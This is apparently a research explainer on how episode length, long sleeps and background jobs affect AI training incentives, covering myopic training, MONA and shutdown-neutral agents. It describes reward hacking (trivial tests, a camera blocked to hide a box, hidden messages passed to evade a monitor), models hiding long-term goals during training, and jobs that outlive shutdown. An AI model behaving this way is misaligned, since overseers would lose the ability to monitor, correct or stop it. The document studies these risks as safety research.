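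A sleep doesn't always lengthen the incentivized episode. If the reward depends only on a file that the agent finished before it slept, and nothing can change the file or its score while it sleeps, the agent gains nothing by thinking about that period. Developers might find this hard to guarantee. Carlsmith warns against editing the rewards for past episodes, because a model could learn to care that nobody ever changes a number in a database, which would give it a reason to keep control of the database indefinitely.

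Training on long waits also takes a lot of time. A six-month run can fit only 25 week-long episodes in sequence, although developers could run many in parallel. For a goal such as a company's profit over the next year, Carlsmith notes that there isn't enough time to repeatedly let the model act, wait a year and then reward it. He expects developers to reward short-term behavior that seems likely to lead to the long-term result, or to build agents from models they never trained directly on that result.

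He also thinks that training on longer episodes makes goals that reach past the episode somewhat more likely. Neither month-long nor five-minute episodes directly push a model to care about the year after. But month-long episodes give it more practice at predicting distant consequences and planning around them, and it could use those habits to pursue a long-term goal. He admits that part of this is an intuition he can't fully justify.

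Carlsmith defines the episode in calendar time, but a model may not measure time that way. It might learn to count simulated time steps, tokens or its own passes through a problem. Carlsmith imagines an assistant that learns to finish its tasks within 100 clicks or keystrokes because training imposed that budget. The budget might cover ten minutes in training but a year in a harness that allows long sleeps, and the model would not detect that it had gone past its limit. Conversely, in a test environment whose clock jumps ahead, the gradients can respond to consequences only seconds later in real time while the model practices planning over what appear to be weeks. Carlsmith thinks this uncertainty about units makes goals beyond the episode more likely, because a goal confined to an episode must be confined to some amount of calendar time.

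### Jobs and notes that outlive a session

An asynchronous job can outlast the session that started it, and so can a note in a file. Suppose Monday's session starts a six-day job and leaves a note about it, and Sunday's session reads the note and earns a reward for the result. The note lets Monday's session affect Sunday's, but whether the two belong to one incentivized episode depends on how training assigns the reward. If training adjusts each session's actions using only that session's reward, Monday's session gets no credit for the result. If both sessions share the reward, or a grader waits until Sunday to score Monday's work, the episode is six days long.

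*Fitness-Seekers* (2026), from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, defines an episode as the set of actions that share reward with the current action. An episode need not match a transcript. A model might do a task and then, in the same transcript, earn a separate reward for honestly reporting its mistakes, which would make two episodes. Many transcripts might also be part of a single episode if the work in them earns one reward together.

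These arguments are often about reward-seekers. OpenAI uses this term for a model that forms a picture of its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards, either because it values the grader's approval or because approval helps it reach another goal. If such a model wants reward only for its current episode, it gains from a takeover only if it succeeds before the episode ends or cooperates with other episodes. Redwood Research therefore asks how long the model *thinks* its episode is. A model that treats its whole deployment as one episode has much more time to take over, and a harness with long sleeps can make such a deployment last for months.

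*Fitness-Seekers* also describes a model with a narrower goal, which is to maximize the return on each single action, meaning the discounted sum of the rewards from that action onward. If the episode has one reward at the end and no discounting, every action has the same return, and the model normally behaves like one that wants reward for the whole episode. Redwood Research suggests that it might still be safer, because a takeover in one action would be nearly impossible, and a takeover over many actions would require the model, at each action, to rely on its later actions to share the reward.

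Neither point requires the action to be short. The return on the action that starts a week-long job includes the reward that arrives a week later, so limiting which action the model favors does not limit how late the payoff can come. A single call can also launch a script that takes thousands of steps while the agent sleeps. One action therefore gives the agent little power only if the harness limits what that action can start.

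*Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward* (2026) tentatively gives a 55% chance that near-future reward-seekers will want reward only for the current episode. It gives a 25% chance that they will want reward beyond it and hide this during training to protect their goals, and a 20% chance that they will want reward beyond it without hiding this. These estimates rest partly on how episodes are linked. If several copies of a model work on shared code and each earns reward for its own part, a copy that neglects its own part to help the others scores lower, so training discourages loyalty to other copies. In deployment, where that pressure may be missing, notes passed between copies could make it easier for a model to come to care about later episodes as well as its own.

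Models that care only about the current episode should also be easier to catch. Developers can run an "honest test", in which they give the model real control over its reward inside an isolated system and see whether it takes advantage. A model with no interest in future episodes loses nothing if developers then decide not to deploy it. Long waits weaken this advantage, because if an episode lasts a week and developers would stop it after an hour, the model would lose almost seven days of possible reward, and the test has to offer more than that. A comment on *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* makes the milder claim that the unwanted preferences of models that care only about the current episode are probably "more materially and temporally bounded" than those of models that scheme for long-term goals.

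### An episode that ends when a door opens

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, propose an agent whose episode ends with a physical event. The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. Its actions are pieces of text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. An episode has m steps, and at step j the agent maximizes the expected value of

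rⱼ + rⱼ₊₁ + … + rₘ₋₁

Rewards in later episodes don't count. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and the reward for any remaining steps is 0. Every episode has a time limit.

The agent can affect the outside world only through the operator, who can leave the room only after the episode ends. By then the agent has received all the reward it tries to maximize, so power outside the room is useless to it. It may still seek power inside the room. With 20 steps left, for example, it would lose up to 20 in reward if the door opened, so it has a reason to keep the operator from leaving early.

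This design still works if the agent sleeps inside the room. If the operator takes a week to reply, one step lasts a week, but no effect of the agent's actions can leave the room and return soon enough to change its reward. The protection comes from blocking causal paths, so it works equally well whether the horizon is measured in steps or hours. The design would break if the agent could start a job outside the room, such as on a rented server, and earn a reward for the result. The agent would then have a reason to influence the server, the network and anyone who might interrupt the job.

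Unfortunately, many of the waits that make agents useful are for something outside the room, such as a colleague's reply, a change on a web page or a build on another machine. A week-long computation on the computer in the room would fit the design, but the operator would have to stay in the room all week.

Cohen and colleagues also point out that the agent has to learn how its reward works, and might wrongly conclude that what counts is the number stored in the computer's memory. It might then try to trick the operator so that, after leaving the room, the operator starts a process that would later change that number. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, the agent can't tell from experience whether its belief is right.

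They respond by making the agent favor models of the world that need little memory during an episode. A model that uses ℓ cells of memory starts with a weight proportional to βˡ, where β is between 0 and 1. With β = 0.5, ten extra cells cut the weight by a factor of 1,024. A model in which the outside world changes during the episode should need extra cells, because it has to keep track of more than the room. They prove that, if this assumption holds, the probability that the agent eventually uses only harmless models approaches 1 as β approaches 0.

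The proof covers the agent's behavior only "eventually", after enough learning. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), which restates the result, still has only informal arguments about the period before that. The main one is that the agent will probably learn that an open door means no more reward well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans. The algorithm is also far too demanding for any real computer to run.

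Another weakness is that the agent could blackmail the operator. It doesn't care about the outside world, so it could threaten harm there unless the operator gives it a high reward. Cohen and colleagues reply that it could carry out the threat only through the operator, who can avoid the harm by doing nothing after leaving.

For an agent built on a language model, the equivalent of the door would be software that permanently fixes the reward and stops every job at the same moment, before any effect can leave a sealed test environment. A session time-out does only part of this, because background jobs can continue after the session closes.

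### Goals that outrun training

Even a well-sealed episode limits only what training rewards. A model's goals could still extend beyond the episode, as the gold-coin example shows. Carlsmith suggests that goals may have no time limits unless training adds them. A model given five minutes to solve a math problem might still have the goal that someone solve it after the time is up.

Training discourages a long-term goal when pursuing it lowers the model's reward. If the model spends its five minutes writing a letter that urges the world to solve the problem within the next century, it gets a low score. Developers can discourage such goals further by offering the model a choice between coins now and more coins later, and penalizing it for choosing the later coins. Carlsmith thinks this could work well if done before the model understands that it is in training. After that, a model that wants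 coins over all time might take the coins now to avoid being changed.

These tests also need the right unit for "later". If developers only offer more coins after 50 further calls, a model might learn to ignore coins that are many calls away but still sleep for a month in one call to get more. The tests would have to include offers that take few calls but a long time.

Short episodes could produce a model with long-term goals in several other ways. The table illustrates six of them with a model that collects stamps and earns a reward every midnight for that day's stamps.

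| Route | Example | Relevant unit | Effect of a long sleep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating people | The model copies the long-term plans of a business owner from its training text | Calendar time, as people plan | Makes slow plans cheap to carry out |
| Simplicity | "Collect stamps" is a simpler goal than "collect stamps until 11:59 tonight" | None, because the goal has no limit | None on how the goal arises |
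| Outer selection | Training updates 100 models every 10 days, and every 50 days copies of the best 50 replace the rest | Time between rounds of selection | Lets a few calls span a whole round |
| Trade | Someone gives the model stamps today in return for a payment tomorrow | Time until the model must pay | Lets it return to pay in one call |
| Forecasts in the reward | A judge rewards today's work for its expected effect on next year's collection | How far ahead the judge looks | None, because the reward comes first |
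| Deception | A model that wants only blue stamps collects every color so that training won't change it | Time until it is free to act | Lets it wait at little cost |

The routes differ in how much pressure they involve. Carlsmith expects outer selection to be weaker than the gradients in many cases. Training also discourages a trade that lowers the day's reward. The deception route is more troubling because training could favor it. The model that wants only blue stamps passes up other stamps and earns less reward. If it started to care about the future, it would collect every color to protect its goal, and earn more.

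Trade doesn't require contact. In the button example, an agent might expect the agent in every other episode to reason exactly as it does. If they all press, each one after the first ends up with 1 − 10 = −9, and if they all refuse, each ends up with 0. The agent might therefore refuse to press, even though it cares only about its own episode. Limits on calls or hours don't prevent this, because the agreement exists only in the agents' reasoning.

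A related problem arises when an agent doesn't know what time it is. Suppose pressing the button gives a reward of 1 now but reduces the reward at every step after the thousandth by 10. An agent that knows it is at step 5 presses, but one that thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it is already past step 1,000 refuses, because it expects to lose more than 1. If the penalty instead begins on a set date, an agent that wakes from a sleep with no record of the time could have the same uncertainty, even if it counts its calls perfectly.

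Redwood Research speculates that a model might expect some future AI to take power, find the record of the current episode and reward the model for having helped. The model could wait years for that reward without having to sleep or make any calls. For models that monitor other AIs, *Fitness-Seekers* suggests that developers could avoid keeping the records, so that nobody could train on those records later. It also suggests that short-term goals are unlikely to survive much reflection. A model that wants only its current reward has little reason to pass that goal on, so even a small long-term interest might come to dominate over time.

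### Approval in place of outcomes

Some proposals avoid long episodes by rewarding each action immediately, based on how good a supervisor thinks it is. An agent trained this way can start a six-hour job and get its reward seconds later. Critics argue that immediate rewards make training harder without shortening the agent's plans.

Their central point is mathematical. Let M(s, a) be the supervisor's approval of action a in situation s. A far-sighted agent with discount factor γ will prefer the same actions if it receives the reward

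R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ · max M(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next situation and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. For example, suppose the supervisor gives 99 for starting a job and sleeping, 50 for doing a rival task instead and 100 for collecting the job's result. With γ = 0.99 per call, the equivalent reward for starting the job is 99 − 0.99 × 100 = 0, and the reward for collecting the result is 100. The far-sighted agent starts the job because it looks ahead to the 100, and the myopic agent starts it because it gets 99 immediately.

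If the myopic agent learns to predict the supervisor's approval by working out what the job will produce, it also plans six hours ahead. The incentivized episode still lasts only seconds, because the reward depends on a forecast. Carlsmith similarly thinks that training for long-term goals makes goals beyond the episode more likely, whether the episodes are long or short.

Defenders of approval reply that mistakes in approval are less dangerous than mistakes in a reward for outcomes. An agent rewarded for collecting berries might decide that the best way to get them is to take over the world, and an automatic berry counter would reward the takeover. A supervisor who had to approve each step would probably object long before the agent succeeded. The critics answer that a person watching just as closely could also penalize those steps in ordinary training.

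They also doubt that a supervisor can judge an agent's steps without being exposed to manipulation. Suppose an agent writes a novel one paragraph at a time, and the finished book would contain pro-AI propaganda. To judge the first paragraph, the supervisor has to predict the rest of the book, and an accurate prediction might include the propaganda. But a supervisor who can't predict in that much detail may be unable to approve the first steps of a complicated engineering project.

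Rewarding the agent for acting as a trusted person would have acted avoids some of this, because the supervisor doesn't have to judge the results of the agent's actions. It is less clear that such an agent could outperform the people it learned to imitate.

If an agent takes part in a long debate and receives one reward at the end, its training is far-sighted when measured in the agent's own steps. But if a judge scores only the arguments, before anyone has acted on them, the training is still myopic about events in the world. A six-hour sleep is the reverse case, because six hours pass in the world during a single step by the agent.

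Supervisors may want to wait those six hours for the result, because they could then judge the decision to start a job much better while still approving each action separately. But their approval would then depend on what actually happened, so the incentivized episode would again last at least six hours, and the agent would gain from anything it could do in that time to make the result look good.

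## Training experiments that limit how far ahead a model is optimized

Training usually makes the choices that led to a reward more likely. Developers can limit this so that a result affects only the choices close to it, and researchers have tried limits of one token, one episode and one decision. Others have set no such limit but trained agents to have no preference about how long they run.

### Cutting between tokens

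A language model is trained to predict each next token in a text, and the loss measures its error at each position. Its predictions also draw on its internal computations at earlier positions, so training adjusts those computations to reduce later errors. Carlsmith warns that a developer who treated each token as an episode would wrongly conclude that training never pushes the model to prepare for later tokens.

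Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, measured how much preparing for later tokens matters. They trained some models normally and others "myopically", by blocking the gradients from the loss at one position to the computation at earlier positions. A myopic model can still use the results of its earlier computations, but training doesn't adjust those computations to help with later predictions. If it does as well as a normal model, the computation that helps with the next token must happen to help with later ones too, which they call the breadcrumbs hypothesis. If it does worse, the normal model was doing extra computation for future tokens, which they call pre-caching.

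They first built an artificial task that favors pre-caching. At each position n, the model receives a random number xₙ and a switch. If the switch is off, the correct output is xₙ. If it is on, the correct output is

sin(10xₙ₋₁) + sin(10xₙ₋₂) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀)

A small model has trouble computing ten sines at once, but it can easily compute each one when its number arrives and store the result. Normally trained models learned to do this even when the switch was on only 1% of the time, which left a 90% chance that the model would never use a given sine. Their scaled error at that setting was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic model and 1.26 for a model that always answers zero.

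The difference was much smaller on ordinary text. Wu and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2, an early language model, with 124 million parameters (adjustable numbers). The loss was 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training, so the myopic model gave the correct token about 11% less probability on average. A model given only the current token had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model still used earlier text well. It did slightly better than the normal model at the start of a text and worse later. In another family of models, with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, pre-caching became more important as the models grew. These models are all tiny compared with the ones that run agents today, so the small gap for GPT-2 is mainly of historical interest.

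Wu and colleagues suggest that myopic models might be easier to understand, because everything they compute at a position helps predict the next token. But blocking gradients between tokens doesn't make an agent short-sighted in time. Suppose a model learns from records of engineers who start long jobs, run a sleep command and then use the results. A myopic model can learn to write the same command because it is the correct next token at that point, and the foresight comes from the engineers. The command and the job's result may also be only a few dozen tokens apart, whether the wait was six seconds or six hours. The experiments measured how well models predict text, so we can't tell from them whether a myopic model would act for the sake of distant consequences.

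### Cutting between episodes

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether agents give up reward now for more reward later when their training is supposed to count only the present. Their agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own past self. At each step it either cooperates or defects, and it receives

(1 if it cooperated at the previous step) − (1/2 if it cooperates now) − 1/2

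An agent that always cooperates receives a reward of 0 per step, and one that always defects receives −1/2. At any single step, however, defecting gives 1/2 more reward than cooperating. An agent with a discount factor of 0 should therefore always defect. If it cooperates, something in its training has led it to give up immediate reward for future reward.

Agents trained with REINFORCE, a method that makes actions more likely when reward follows them, almost always defected. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, in which many agents learn in parallel. Every T steps, the training program replaced the worst 20% of the agents with copies of the best 20%. Many agents learned to cooperate, although each still had a discount factor of 0. The effect was strongest with large populations and small values of T.

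Selection can work over a longer period than each agent's own learning. To isolate this effect, Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with an outer layer of REINFORCE that added up the rewards from the last T steps. Agents then cooperated only when T was greater than 1.

Population-based training produced cooperation even at T = 1, for a different reason. An agent's current reward partly depends on what it did at the previous step, so selection favors agents that cooperated then, even when it is based on only one step of reward. Suppose five agents all cooperate and earn 0, and then one starts to defect. It earns 1/2, so the program copies it over one of the cooperators. At the next step the new defector earns 1/2, but the original one earns −1/2 because of its own earlier defection. The program copies the new defector over the original one, which leaves two defectors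 and three cooperators.

A similar correlation can distort Q-learning's estimates of what each action is worth. An agent that rarely changes its behavior mostly sees cooperation after cooperation, which gives a reward of 0, and defection after defection, which gives −1/2, so it can estimate that cooperation is at least as good as defection. Ten of 30 Q-learning agents with a discount factor of 0 ended up cooperating most of the time, and some still did after 50,000 steps. This happened only when the researchers started the agents with an artificial memory of a bad result from defecting and set the previous step to cooperation. Without this setup, the agents always learned to defect, so the result is better evidence that the problem can occur than that it is common.

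Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy called context swapping, which moves the agents among copies of the environment at every step so that the benefit of one agent's cooperation goes to another. Context swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without population-based training, although small populations with T = 1 still cooperated up to 20% of the time. In a simulated news service, population-based training made the recommendation system accurate sooner but also changed users' interests faster and further, and context swapping did not noticeably reduce those changes.

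Every action in the prisoner's dilemma lasts one step. If a single action could cooperate and then sleep until the benefit arrived, its reward would include both the loss of 1/2 and the benefit of 1, so an agent with a discount factor of 0 would choose it even without population-based training. Context swapping wouldn't prevent this if the agents changed places after each action, because the agent would receive the benefit before it moved. If they changed places every hour, a benefit six hours away would go to another agent, but the harness would have to move agents while they slept.

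### Cutting between decision steps

In *MONA* ("Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval"), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) train an agent on each decision without counting later rewards, and have an overseer judge the decision's likely long-term effects. The Google DeepMind team wanted to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward through behavior that its designers don't want. MONA is for hacks that take several steps, such as tampering with a test and then exploiting it, and it should work even if nobody can detect the hack.

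In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent chooses its action at step i to maximize the expected discounted sum of rewards up to the end of the run. A MONA agent maximizes only

Iᵢ + Aᵢ

where Iᵢ is the immediate reward and Aᵢ is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. MONA therefore uses a discount factor of 0 and adds a forecast.

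Farquhar and colleagues say an agent has a control incentive over something if it could earn more by controlling that thing directly. In a diagram of causes and effects, this requires a path from the agent's action, through that thing, to a reward the agent is maximizing. They prove that a MONA agent has control incentives over the state its action immediately affects, the immediate reward and the approval, but not over any later state or reward. This is because later rewards aren't part of what it maximizes at the current step. An ordinary agent also has control incentives over all later states and rewards. A MONA agent still has a reason to mislead the overseer about its current action.

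#### Three tests

In the first experiment, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for how thoroughly they covered the problem. With ordinary training, the agent learned to write tests that were correct but trivial. When the problem was to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and submitted code that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent used Python's sorting function. Across the problems, MONA agents earned less reward in training than ordinarily trained agents but did better on tests the researchers had kept hidden.

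The second test was about hidden messages. A model summarized a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan using only its summary. The researchers designed the data so that nationality predicted the rewarded decision every time, while income and expenses predicted it only 70% of the time. With a reward of 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

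A monitor penalized any mention of nationality, and both agents learned to avoid the penalty. But the ordinary agent scored above 0.4 because it described English applicants more negatively than Welsh ones and used the tone to decide. Switching the nationalities and leaving everything else the same sharply lowered its score. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and the switch did not affect its score. Its training never credited the summary for the later decision, so passing on a hidden message earned it no reward.

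The third test was a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earned a reward of 1 for each box it pushed into the hole, and the run ended when the camera detected a box going in. The designers wanted the agent to push in only one box. Agents that looked far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box and then pushed both into the hole. A MONA agent with accurate approval pushed in only one. An agent that already blocked the camera every time unlearned the hack when trained with MONA, which suggests that MONA does more than steer agents away from discovering hacks.

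#### Approval that depends on results

The protection depends on where the approval comes from. In a variation of the loan test, the researchers gave each summary to a model that was no longer being trained and scored the summary by whether that model made the rewarded decision. Training still counted only one step at a time, but the agent again learned to reveal nationality through its tone, because this led the other model to make the rewarded decision.

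Farquhar and colleagues want approval to depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on what happens when the agent carries it out. They rank several ways to produce approval. In the safest, the overseer imagines finishing the task personally and approves actions that would help. The overseer can also predict how useful an action will be if the agent continues, which allows plans that the overseer couldn't carry out alone. Consulting a research team or a prediction market allows still more plans, but the forecast might not show that a high reward would come from a hack. At the other extreme, the overseer runs the real task to the end and bases approval on the final reward, which turns MONA back into ordinary reinforcement learning.

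Even with good approval, MONA can't stop a hack that takes one step. In the programming experiment, the agent could write code that recognizes each test case and returns the expected answer. An agent might also find a longer hack by chance if its first step looked good. And MONA agents will miss excellent strategies that the overseer doesn't understand, such as a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo that at first puzzled expert players. Because of this drawback, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, which they considered weak enough to monitor in other ways.

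#### Looking M steps ahead

A variant called M-step myopia lets the agent count more than one step. With M = 3, for example, it maximizes

Iᵢ + γIᵢ₊₁ + γ²Iᵢ₊₂ + A

where A is now the overseer's approval of the position reached after those steps. M = 1 is MONA, and if M equals the length of the whole run, the method is ordinary reinforcement learning. Rewards beyond the limit count for nothing.

In the camera test, a larger M made the agent better at completing the task but also more likely to block the camera. When the overseer's forecasts were poor, the agent needed a larger M to finish the task at all, but some settings still gave good results without hacking. In another version, the agent needed up to three boxes to block the camera, so the hack took more steps and a larger M was safe. Developers can't count on this in practice, because they won't know how many steps the shortest hack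 takes.

An agent that sleeps makes M even harder to choose. If it starts a six-hour job in one step, sleeps in the next and collects the result in the third, M = 3 is enough for the result to count toward the decision to start the job. If it polls every 30 seconds instead, M would have to exceed 700. A developer who tested M = 3 only on a polling agent would conclude that it covers about a minute and a half.

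### A six-hour job inside one step

Farquhar and colleagues define a step as ending when the agent gets a reward or a response from its environment that it could act on. A step can therefore last any amount of time. If one blocking call starts a job, waits six hours and returns the result, the whole job is a single step. If the job is asynchronous, the wait belongs to a later step or is spread over many steps.

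Before an asynchronous job starts, the overseer has to predict what the program will do for six hours, whether it will finish, how useful the result will be and whether the agent is likely to use it well. The overseer has to judge the agent's later decision to sleep separately, because something may need attention before the job ends.

When a job's result arrives, it can safely enter the agent's next observation, and the overseer can use it to judge what the agent does next, but it must not affect the reward for starting the job. Suppose an agent can start either an honest job or one with an extra line of code that fools an automatic check. The overseer expects either job to be worth 80, because the extra line doesn't look useful. The check would score the honest job's result at 80 and the other's at 100. The reward for starting each job depends on how the harness handles the wait.

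| Handling of the job | Reward for the honest job | Reward for the job that fools the check |
|---|---|---|
| The overseer scores the decision before the job runs | 80 | 80 or less |
| The overseer waits six hours and uses the check's score | 80 | 100 |
| One call starts the job, waits and returns the check's score as the immediate reward | 80 | 100 |

Waiting for the score recreates the problem that Farquhar and colleagues found with the frozen model. The blocking call fails for a different reason, because it turns a six-hour hack into a single-step hack, which MONA was never meant to stop. A developer who wants MONA's protection should therefore separate starting a job from collecting its result, and finalize the reward for starting it before the job can produce anything.

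This arrangement also saves time in training. Farquhar and colleagues implement MONA for language models by splitting each run into single steps before they update the model. Once the overseer has scored the decision to start a job, that step can be used for training, even if the job has hours left to run. The agent has to wait for the job's results only to learn how to use them.

But overseers also learn from results. If jobs that fool the check keep appearing to succeed, an overseer who trusts the check may start to approve of the extra line. Each job's reward would still not depend on its own result, but past results would gradually change what training rewards, much as selection between rounds did in Krueger and colleagues' experiments. An overseer could reduce this risk by learning only from results that someone has checked in another way.

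Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent acts as well as an ideal far-sighted agent if approval exactly matches the value of the best possible continuation. The usefulness of the forecast therefore doesn't depend on the step being short. The agent is restricted by having to use plans that the overseer can recognize as good.

Farquhar and colleagues advise using the largest step that overseers can evaluate accurately, as long as it is safely smaller than a step in which the agent could do unacceptable harm. They give a turn of dialogue and a single web request as examples of natural steps, but neither has a fixed duration. For a six-hour job, a developer might wake the agent every hour. The overseer would then use the job's progress so far to judge whether to let it continue, and would need to forecast only the next part.

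Waking the agent helps only if someone can stop the job. If a program sends a thousand emails in its first minute, waking the agent after one hour instead of six doesn't reduce the damage. Waking it every 30 seconds for six hours would produce 720 decisions to approve, most of them with almost nothing new to judge. The right step size therefore depends on how much can change before the overseer or the agent can respond, and neither the number of calls nor the number of hours fully measures that.

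Farquhar and colleagues came closest to testing steps of different lengths in an experiment where two agents bid against each other in auctions. Each auction could last any number of turns, but neither agent could choose to wait for hours. The MONA agents learned from one auction at a time. The researchers expected agents with ordinary training to cooperate across auctions by taking turns to win at very low prices. Those agents tried this but went back to bidding competitively, as the MONA agents did, so the experiment didn't show whether limiting training to one auction at a time made any difference.

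### Training agents not to care how long they run

Another approach tries to remove the agent's interest in avoiding shutdown without changing its horizon. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, train agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. A trajectory is everything that happens in a run until shutdown. Such an agent would rather collect three coins than two in an hour-long run, but has no preference between an hour-long run and a two-hour run.

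Thornley and colleagues define preference by behavior. An agent prefers an option if it always chooses it, and lacks a preference if it chooses at random. They want an agent to choose at random whether to delay its own shutdown. In the real world, though, an agent can usually change only the probability of an early shutdown, and it often has to give something up to do so. They compare an agent that does this to a person who freely decides to settle a question by flipping a coin, and then pays to bias the coin. They expect training to remove such self-defeating behavior from capable agents, although they call their more detailed argument for this somewhat speculative.

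To produce random choices, they have the agent repeat the same small task many times without remembering its earlier attempts. In attempt i, a coin of value c earns

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here N is the number of times the agent has already chosen a run of this length, k is the number of available lengths, and m is the most it could collect in a run of this length. The constant λ is between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.9 and two available lengths, suppose the agent chose a short run in its first attempt. In the second, the formula multiplies the reward for another short run by 0.95 and the reward for a long run by 1.05. Alternating would earn the most, but the agent can't remember what it chose last time, so the best it can do is choose each length half the time and collect as much as possible in either case.

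Thornley and colleagues tested this on a small grid with coins and a button that delayed shutdown from four timesteps to eight. They measured neutrality, which is 0 if the agent always chooses the same episode length and 1 if it chooses the two lengths equally often. Agents with ordinary training nearly always pressed the button and averaged 0.20 for neutrality, while agents with the new reward averaged 0.99. The agents with the new reward collected 90% of the value available for the length they chose, compared with 94% for the ordinary agents, and learned about as quickly.

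Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the method to neural networks and tested them on 200 grids that weren't in the training data. Depending on the training algorithm, the agents had a neutrality of 0.75 or 0.77 and collected 11% or 18% more of the available value than agents with ordinary training. The researchers also trained a language model to choose among five written options, some of which included pressing a button that "increases the time that you have to act". The model reached a neutrality of 0.96 and always chose the best coin for the length it had selected. But it only picked a written answer, so it never had to wait or use the extra time.

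### What length means for a sleeping agent

Both teams define the length of a trajectory as the time until shutdown, but in their grids they measure time in moves. An agent can wait by walking into a wall, which keeps it in place, but each timestep of waiting still takes one move. The number of moves therefore always matches the time that has passed, which is no longer true if an agent can sleep. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes the same training as making agents neutral about the length of their history. For a language-model agent, a six-hour sleep might add only one entry to that history.

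Measuring length in calls would defeat the purpose of the training. An agent could make 40 short calls and shut down after 20 minutes, or replace one call with a six-hour sleep and shut down that evening. Both runs have 40 calls, so the agent could prefer the longer one and might resist shutdown to complete it. The sleeping version of a job, with 40 calls, and the polling version, with 759, would also count as different lengths. Training would then reward the agent for choosing to poll in half of its runs, although both versions finish at the same time.

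Clock time avoids both problems but brings others. An agent that can sleep for any amount of time has infinitely many run lengths to choose from, but the reward formula needs a fixed number of them. A developer could group the lengths by hour, which would give k = 24 for runs of up to a day, but the agent could still prefer a later shutdown within the same hour. The developer would also have to estimate m for each group, since a run that ends after two hours can't include the result of a six-hour job.

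These estimates may not need to be very accurate. In another test, Thornley and colleagues stopped dividing by m and varied the value of one length's coin from a tenth of the other's to ten times as much. Neutrality stayed above 0.5, so the agents still chose the less likely length at least 11% of the time. Thornley and colleagues argue that even agents that are only fairly neutral would probably not give anything up to influence their shutdown.

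A clock could interfere with the training, because the method requires the agent to see the same thing at the start of every attempt. An agent that can read the time might choose a long run in even minutes and a short run in odd ones. Its choices would look random over many attempts, but at any one minute it would have a firm preference. Notes from earlier runs would cause a similar problem, because the agent could use them to alternate between long and short runs.

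It is also unclear when a run ends if jobs the agent started can continue without it. Suppose someone shuts the agent down after an hour, but a program it started keeps running for five more. The agent could be neutral about being shut down and still use background jobs to continue its work afterward. To prevent this, developers would have to count a run as lasting until everything the agent started has stopped, and make shutdown stop those jobs too.

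*Towards shutdownable agents*, in a LessWrong summary of the later work, suggests letting agents affect how long they run by emitting a token that stops them, asking for more time or spending resources to keep going. These options could train neutrality about different things. An agent that learned when to stop writing might be neutral about how many tokens it produces but still prefer a sleep of six days to one of six hours. The summary reports that trained agents were significantly less likely to spend resources to influence their shutdown in unfamiliar tests, which is encouraging but doesn't show which unit of length they had learned to be neutral about.

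### Testing steps and time separately

None of these experiments let an agent choose how long a single action would last. Wu and colleagues worked with positions in a text, and Krueger and colleagues with steps of equal length. Farquhar and colleagues used two-step tasks and grids in which each move took one step. In Thornley and colleagues' grids, runs could vary in length, but individual moves could not. A model that learned to ignore rewards many steps away would therefore have behaved the same as one that learned to ignore rewards far off in time.

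A small change to Krueger and colleagues' game could separate the two. The benefit of cooperating could arrive after 100 timesteps instead of one, and the agent could choose to sleep for up to 100 timesteps in a single action. One group would receive credit for everything that happened before the action ended, and the other only for what happened within one timestep of the action's start. The first group should learn to cooperate and sleep, while the second should learn to defect.

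The researchers could then train a third group with sleeps of no more than one timestep, so that it learned to defect, and allow long sleeps only afterward. If these agents began to cooperate and sleep without further training, they would have learned to ignore rewards many actions away, but not rewards far away in time. If they kept defecting, the result would be harder to interpret, because they might have learned to ignore rewards far away in time or might never have learned what a long sleep can do.

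## Experiments on whether agents can track and control elapsed time

An agent can plan around elapsed time only if it can tell how much time has passed. People have a rough sense of this, but a language model receives only tokens, so it must infer it from clues such as a timestamp, the output of a clock command or the length of its own text.

### Tokens as a clock

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, propose that models treat tokens as units of time. Their Token-Time Hypothesis rests on a simple relation:

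elapsed time = number of tokens × seconds per token

A model writes at a fairly steady speed, so it could estimate how long it has been writing from the length of its output. It can't estimate the time between messages this way, because it computes nothing while it waits. The length of the user's message doesn't help either, since a user may spend ten minutes on one sentence or paste in a long document in a second.

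Even to estimate how long its own output takes, the model would need information about its generation speed. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) gives the example of 200 tokens of code, which might take 4 seconds to generate on a data-center chip, 8 through an online service and 20 on a home computer. The tokens available to the model are the same in each case.

Tool calls further weaken the link between tokens and elapsed time. *Timely Machine* (2026) adds the duration of every tool call to the time spent generating text, so an agent's total time is no longer proportional to its tokens. If the model in the earlier six-hour job examples writes 100 tokens per second, a token clock would measure 200 seconds for the sleeping agent's run and about 63 minutes for the polling agent's. Both runs last 6 hours 19.5 minutes, so the clock underestimates the sleeping agent's time by a factor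 of 114 and the polling agent's by a factor of 6.

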